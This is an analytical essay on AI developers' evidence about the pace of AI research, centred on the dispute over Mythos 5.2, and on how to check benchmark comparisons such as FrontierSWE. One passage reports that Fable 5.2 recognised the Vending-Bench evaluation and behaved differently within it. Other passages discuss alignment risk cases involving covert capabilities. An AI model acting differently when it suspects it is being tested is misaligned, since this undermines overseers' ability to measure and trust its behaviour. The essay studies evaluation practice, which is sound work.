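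A clear change of slope could come from more computing power, new data or a research breakthrough rather than from AI, so Anthropic also looks at how much more productive its models make its staff. It once estimated that doubling overall progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood argues that progress would much more than double if staff did the same work 40 times as fast, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double it. If progress rises as a power of the speed of work, a fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The same survey answer could therefore put the company well below a threshold of doubled progress or close to it.

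### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Under Anthropic's policy, its models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic takes a doubling of the pace as the mark of dramatic acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by that point the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

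METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. Its main result, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

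Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported that internal use of the model had not doubled the pace of its AI research. The interval around the estimate of 1.88 extends to 2.28, and thezvi points out that 32 of 100 refits gave a ratio of two or more. The interval is narrower than METR's, so the 1.88 appears to be a separate calculation from the 1.9.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of models involved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's names for them and the months when their training ended, and thezvi relates them to the released products:

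| METR's name | Training ended | Relation to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | Unreleased |
| Model 3 | August–September | Mythos 5.2 is a variant of it |
| Model 4 | September–October | Unreleased, and included in the estimate of about 1.9 |

METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released Mythos 5.2. thezvi considers it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay under the threshold, but ordinary differences between snapshots could also explain the gap. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included Anthropic's newest unreleased models.

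There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's finding. The test in its earlier cards is whether AI itself has doubled the pace of progress, not whether progress has doubled for any reason. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The card also concerns one model, while the slope reflects a year in which staff mostly used earlier ones. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than in those years, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

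Some of these points can also count against Anthropic. If AI's contribution is growing, an average over the past year understates the current pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. The staff polls also suggest acceleration, though METR considered them very weak evidence. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Under the power-law assumption above, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 on Redwood's.

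The best guess is slightly below two, but the evidence can't rule out two. Whether to decide based on the best guess or on what can be ruled out is a policy question, and thezvi is right that an estimate of 1.88 can't justify much confidence. If Anthropic had to show that the ratio was below two, with an interval of the same relative width, the estimate would need to be about 1.65 or lower. This stricter standard would sometimes impose burdensome precautions too early. But the threshold is meant to get security in place before a dangerous acceleration, and being late could be much worse than being a few months early.

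Anthropic's position changed within a day. According to thezvi, it stated in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows for this because it applies where the company will "observe or expect" enough acceleration. The two statements are consistent if the card's finding was only about what Mythos 5.2 was already doing, but a customer who read only that finding would have thought the company was still below the threshold.

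Outsiders can't settle the question from the published data, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He also writes that he shares many of METR's conclusions, and promises that Anthropic will analyze where it stands against its policy.

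### Small steps and fixed thresholds

thezvi has a more general worry about the Mythos 5.2 card. On biology, each model does a little better than the last and each time Anthropic decides that this isn't enough to cross the threshold. He writes that "the frog continues to boil" and doubts that the method would catch the day when a model becomes dangerous.

A rule that compares each release only with the previous model can miss gains that build up over several releases. Suppose each release scores three points higher than the last, and the developer treats any gain under four points as no real change. No release will count as more capable than its predecessor, although after ten releases the model scores 30 points higher than the original. Comparing every release with the original model would detect the change at the second release, when the gain reaches six points.

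Anthropic states its thresholds in absolute terms. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. This standard stays the same as Anthropic releases new models, so a model that meets it crosses the threshold even if it is only slightly better than the last one.

This reply is correct as far as the definition goes, but the developer still needs evidence that isn't relative. For AI research, Anthropic used to have tasks that a model would have to pass before it could speed up research much. Opus 5 beats the highest human thresholds on all but two of them. On one task, it made a program run 449 times as fast, where 300 times corresponds to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model was safely below the capability threshold and stopped relying on them.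 The remaining evidence was mainly the experience of its own staff, who didn't think Opus 5 was close to replacing them, together with the index and the internal measures of acceleration. But people who use a slightly better model every two months may find it hard to judge how much the models have improved overall.

Anthropic's alignment risk assessments have a similar weakness. The assessment for Opus 5 builds on the one for Fable 5, which builds on the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly make up for this, because they set out the full argument for all current models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the case against serious harm from misalignment consists of eight claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported only the changes. According to thezvi, the model's covert capabilities had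 grown and two supporting claims were weaker, but Anthropic thought its conclusions had more support than they needed. He found this acceptable for now, but fears that a company that dismisses each small change may keep an argument long after it has stopped being credible.

Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July and, Help Net Security reports, "low" for the new models in November. So assessment in small steps can detect a change, but the labels don't show how much higher the risk is or how far it could rise before Anthropic held back a model.

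The acceleration threshold at least has a number, but "twice as fast" needs an earlier period to measure against. METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If a company compared each year with the one before, two successive accelerations of 1.4 times would each fall well short of a doubling, though together they would make progress 1.96 times as fast. And if the pace doubled and stayed there, the ratio would return to one within a couple of years, even though progress was still twice as fast as before the doubling.

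## What would a reader need in order to check a comparison?

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check its estimate of its own research pace, but a patient reader can check much more of a launch table, because most rows report tests that other organisations built. The FrontierSWE v2 row in Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.2 is a good example because it looks unusually straightforward. Fable 5.2 scores 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% and Fable 5.1 56.3%. On the face of it, Anthropic gained 13.6 points in one generation and leads OpenAI by 4.4 points.

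FrontierSWE, from the firm Proximal, consists of 34 very long software tasks, and a model has up to 20 hours for each. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives the examples of rewriting the program git in another language, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather-forecasting model.

### Ten fields in one row

Anthropic leaves the methods to the system card and attaches two notes to the launch table that matter here. The Claude models ran with their safeguards on, and every model ran at its highest available effort. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Epoch's description of the test supply most of the other conditions. This is what a reader with those three documents has to work with:

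| Field | What they give | What they leave out | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product names, and the final snapshot for Fable 5.1 | Rivals' snapshots and the dates of the runs | Whether a rerun would test the same Astra |
| Safeguards | On for the Claude models | How many tasks they blocked, what happened next, and the rivals' settings | Whether the models or the safeguards explain a gap |
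| Harness | Proximal's own, called "proximus" | Its prompts and how it manages memory | Whether it suits one company's models better |
| Effort | The highest setting for every model | Tokens used | Whether the models used similar amounts of computation |
| Token and time limits | 20 hours per task, and at most a million tokens of context for Fable 5.1 | The rivals' token limits | Whether a model ran out of room |
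| Attempts | Five per task, averaged | How crashed attempts count | Whether software faults lowered a score |
| Task set | Version 2, with 34 tasks | Any corrections since September | Whether Fable 5.1's two published scores come from identical tests |
| Grader | A score from 0% to 100% for each task | How a task earns partial credit | How much better the work is when the score rises by 4.4 points |
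| Who ran it | Proximal, for the September scores | Who ran the November row | Whether an outsider measured every model |
| Interval | None | Variation between runs and between tasks | Whether the lead over Astra is larger than chance |

Readers can easily infer some of this missing information. Anthropic marks the robotics row as an internal run but doesn't mark this one, and Epoch says all models on Proximal's leaderboard run in Proximal's harness, so Proximal very probably measured this whole row.

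In September, Anthropic reported Fable 5.1's score as 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 56.3% in the November table would round to 0.56, so the score fell by between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. Proximal may have rerun the model, corrected a task or changed a grader. The shift is far too small to erase a 13.6-point gain, but if a correction caused it, readers need to know from the task-set field whether Proximal applied the same correction to Astra and Carbon.

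A reader would also need to know how many tasks each average covers and how it treats missing results. Anthropic wrote in September that Fable 5.1 led on 22 of the 33 tasks where every model had a scored result, so at least one model had no score on one of the 34 tasks. If a model averages 65.5% over 33 tasks, counting the missing task as zero lowers its average to 63.6%. That difference of about two points is nearly half of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra. The November row covers different models and may have no missing results, but a reader can't tell from the table or its notes.

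### Time, safeguards and chance

The 20-hour limit makes speed part of the score. Anthropic wrote in the September card that the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task. Hindustan Times quotes a company statement that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. At the full 30%, it can write in 20 hours what Fable 5.1 would write in 26. The real advantage is smaller because the models also spend time waiting for programs to run. Some of the 13.6 points may still come from faster service rather than better engineering. Customers benefit either way, but someone tracking the models' ability would want to separate the two.

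Anthropic also sells a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, and a reader can't tell from the table's notes whether any model used it. Proximal's leaderboard helps a little because it lists the average time and cost per task, so a reader can check how close the models came to the limit. If Fable 5.1 averaged 12 hours, the limit probably had little effect on its score, but if it averaged 19, someone should run it again with more time.

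Safeguards can also affect the gain between generations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic, in early testing across its own products, recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If Fable 5.1 failed any FrontierSWE tasks because of false alarms, part of Fable 5.2's gain comes from better-tuned classifiers. Most of these tasks look unlikely to set off a classifier, though decoding brain recordings might. It is also unclear from the notes whether a blocked task went to an older Opus model or scored zero.

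With so few tasks, even a few blocked ones could affect the comparison. Each task is worth up to 2.9 points, so if OpenAI's safeguards had stopped Astra on two tasks where it would otherwise have scored 75%, that would account for the 4.4-point gap. There is no sign that this happened, but anyone comparing the underlying models would need to rule it out.

Without an interval, readers can't safely conclude that Fable 5.2 is a better engineer than Astra, though most people will. For a paired comparison on 34 tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by √34. The 4.4-point lead exceeds its 95% margin of error only if that standard deviation is below about 13 points. On tasks scored from 0% to 100%, two strong models could easily differ by more than that, in both directions. In September, Fable 5.1 had the best average but did not lead on a third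 of the tasks. Fable 5.2's 13.6-point gain over Fable 5.1 is much safer, since chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the standard deviation were above 40 points.

Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a roughly similar test with 70 scientific computing tasks. It attributes most of the uncertainty to the tasks. A given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. With 34 tasks and the same spread, the error would be 5 to 6.5 points. FrontierSWE gives partial credit, which should narrow the spread, and pairing also reduces the error, so these numbers are somewhat high as estimates of the error in the lead over Astra.

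A reader can estimate part of the uncertainty from the leaderboard, because Proximal also reports the best and worst of the five trials. The highest and lowest of five draws from a bell curve are about 2.33 standard deviations apart on average. In an invented example, a model's best trials average 82% across the tasks and its worst average 58%. That 24-point range implies a standard deviation of about 10 points for a single attempt. Averaging over 170 attempts gives a standard error of 0.8 points, or 1.1 for the difference between two such models. A 4.4-point lead would then be much larger than the variation between runs would explain, and Fable 5.2 would be better on these 34 tasks. The reader would need both models' results on each task to judge whether it would also lead on another 34, because that depends on the differences between tasks.

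### What a fuller record looks like

Epoch AI's entry for DeepSWE, another coding test, is a decent example of what to report. Each configuration runs the whole test four times, and Epoch's data file includes a confidence interval for the variation between runs. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but errors by the model's provider or the testing infrastructure don't count. The file also lists the average cost, output tokens and number of steps for each model at each effort level. These details take only a few lines, and they cover points about crashes and budgets that the FrontierSWE row leaves unclear.

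A comparison is easier to check when the harness and effort level appear next to the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a chart with one score per model, each at the effort level where that model did best. The models ran in various harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. Epoch records the harness and effort level in its data export, but someone who looks only at the chart could easily mistake a comparison of coding systems for a comparison of models.

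Someone has to read the answers to find a faulty grader, because even a complete record of settings doesn't reveal one. Anthropic read Fable 5.1's failed answers on DeepSWE, where the model scored 67.4%, and found that the hidden tests often fitted only one reference solution and failed some that were just as valid or more rigorous. This is plausible, and similar to what OpenAI found on SWE-bench. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't judge how many points Fable 5.1 lost because of the faulty tests, or whether rival companies' models lost as many.

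When a developer changes a test, a reader also needs either the changed version or a rule for recreating it. On ProgramBench, Anthropic dropped the 34 of 200 tasks whose original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, and it removed the usual six-hour limit. Anyone with the benchmark can apply the same rule and get the same 166 tasks. On the physics test CritPt, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements and used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the answers. It calls the result CritPT-Corrected, which should stop people from mixing up the scores, but the corrected version is internal, so readers can't repeat the test.

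It would also help readers to know whether the test could have been in the training data, which isn't one of the ten fields in the table. The ArXivMath problems, for example, come from papers posted in June 2026, the same month Mythos 5.1's knowledge runs to. Anthropic is unusually frank about this, warning that some of the papers' abstracts may have been in the training data and that it hasn't checked. Mythos 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on ArXivMath by only about two problems, so even a little contamination could explain the lead.

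Several groups have proposed standard ways to report details like these. EvalCards, from November 2025, is based on a survey of research on evaluation and documentation that found persistent problems with reproducibility, accessibility and governance. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is a separate proposal. STREAM, from August 2025, is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. Developers following it should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, what baselines they used and how they interpreted the results. The US standards agency NIST issued draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

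A standard form would have saved the work of assembling the FrontierSWE row from three documents, and an empty box is easier to notice than a missing footnote. But the form wouldn't have made the comparison fairer, because a developer can truthfully fill in every box for a new model run at maximum effort and an old one run at medium.

### What independent reruns add

An independent rerun can catch mistakes that no form would reveal, such as a setting that the developer believes is on but isn't. But a reader should first check that the score comes from a new run. Epoch, for example, takes its FrontierSWE scores from Proximal's public leaderboard, so if the same score appears in Anthropic's table, in a newspaper and on Epoch's site, all three are reporting a single measurement.

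Epoch does run other tests itself. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's results for both models in one standard harness at maximum effort. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. This is much better evidence than two companies' own figures. But the lead is only about six of the 43 problems, which is just enough to be statistically significant if GPT-5.5 solved none of the problems that Fable 5 missed.

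Other organisations do similar work on coding. The Center for AI Safety tests every model with the same setup on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a full run by the maintainers of SWE-bench because the scores weren't self-reported by the labs, but noted that the maintainers seldom update the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are quicker to update theirs, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the task-by-task results needed for a paired comparison.

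Agreement between testers is stronger evidence than any single score. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 leads both the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch's Capabilities Index, scoring 173.4 on the latter to Gemini 4 Carbon's 169.8. Because the two indexes weigh different tests in different ways, their agreement is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 was the strongest model overall at its release.

Testers' scores still depend on their own harnesses, as the reliability study of agent leaderboards would suggest. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 97.7% in the one with the provider's memory features. ARC Prize's results column shows a 67-point gain over Claude Opus 5, but the gain shrinks to about 49 points with Fable 5.2's Standard score, assuming Opus 5 also ran in that harness. The harness also changes how Fable 5.2 ranks against GPT-6 Astra. Fable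 5.2 beats Astra's best Standard score by about 16 points, but Astra is slightly ahead when both use their providers' features.

Outsiders usually get only the public version of a model, which suits customers but is the wrong version for measuring what the weights can do. They may also lose access. Anthropic, for example, announced that Fable 5 was unavailable and then that it was back. When a company retires a model for good, nobody outside the company can rerun it as a baseline or update its old score if the test is later corrected.

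Many checks take too long to be practical. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks, and scoring one model takes five attempts at each, with up to 20 hours per attempt. That can add up to 3,400 hours of running time, or nearly five months if the attempts run one after another. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents averaged 11 hours per task on the original version, which is publicly available on the hub. A reader could instead run two models on ten randomly chosen tasks, with one attempt per task. That could expose a wrong model version or a broken tool, but the sample would be too small to confirm a 4.4-point lead.

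Models may also recognise well-known independent tests and behave differently in them. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending business. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Andon Labs reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test, the paper about it, and the lab's practice of publishing misbehaviour. The model treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It also took fewer financial risks, paid 40% more for its stock, and performed poorly. Andon Labs thinks the caution explains only part of the poor performance, because the model also negotiated badly and had trouble remembering things. A developer's test that the model didn't recognise might have measured its business sense better.

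Academic studies also tend to be slower. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points on a capability index between the conditions tested and the frontier at the time. An independent, open and carefully documented study can therefore still describe models or settings that people who want the best have already stopped using.

### What developers have reason to withhold

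Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer that publishes its private tasks risks contamination. A full transcript of a successful attack, or of a model helping with dangerous biology, could help someone repeat it. Transcripts are also commercially valuable because competitors can train their own models on them, which Anthropic treats as a threat it has to defend against. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's findings for a similar reason, that the details would help others speed up too.

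These reasons for secrecy apply to few of the ten fields. A snapshot's name, the date of a run, the number of attempts, the share of tasks blocked and a confidence interval reveal nothing about the questions and next to nothing about how the company built the model. It is harder to decide whether a company should publish its prompts and harness code, because they may contain months of work. Companies often have a strong argument for keeping the tasks and the details of the grader secret.

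Per-task results are a good compromise, because the developer can publish them without the text of the tasks. For FrontierSWE they would come to 170 lines per model. Three invented lines:

| Task | Attempt | Answered by | How it ended | Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | New model | Finished | 0.82 | 14 |
| 7 | 2 | New model, then older model | Safeguard triggered | 0.31 | 9 |
| 21 | 1 | New model | Time limit | 0.55 | 20 |

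With lines like these for each model, a reader could calculate the margin of error, remove the attempts that a fallback model finished, and count the attempts that hit the time limit. Somebody at Anthropic or Proximal must have had the task scores in September, since the card reports how many tasks Fable 5.1 led on. The compromise doesn't help with a faulty grader. It also carries some risk on a private test if a developer can submit many versions of a model and learn from the scores which tasks to work on. Publishing results only for released models would mostly prevent that.

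Private tests also need protection from the developer. Anthropic's 30-day retention of prompts at first kept ARC Prize from testing Fable 5. The company now plans to run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and it lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without retention until that system is ready. If testers qualify, they could run more of their private questions on the model.

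A company can show an outside evaluator what it can't publish. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. An evaluator with that access could read transcripts, inspect the grader and turn off the safeguards, then publish whether the comparison holds without revealing the questions. Readers would still need to know which version the evaluator had, because METR's, as thezvi notes, was stronger at AI research than the released one. The evaluator would also need the same access to the older model, because access to the new one alone could confirm its score but not its improvement over the older one.
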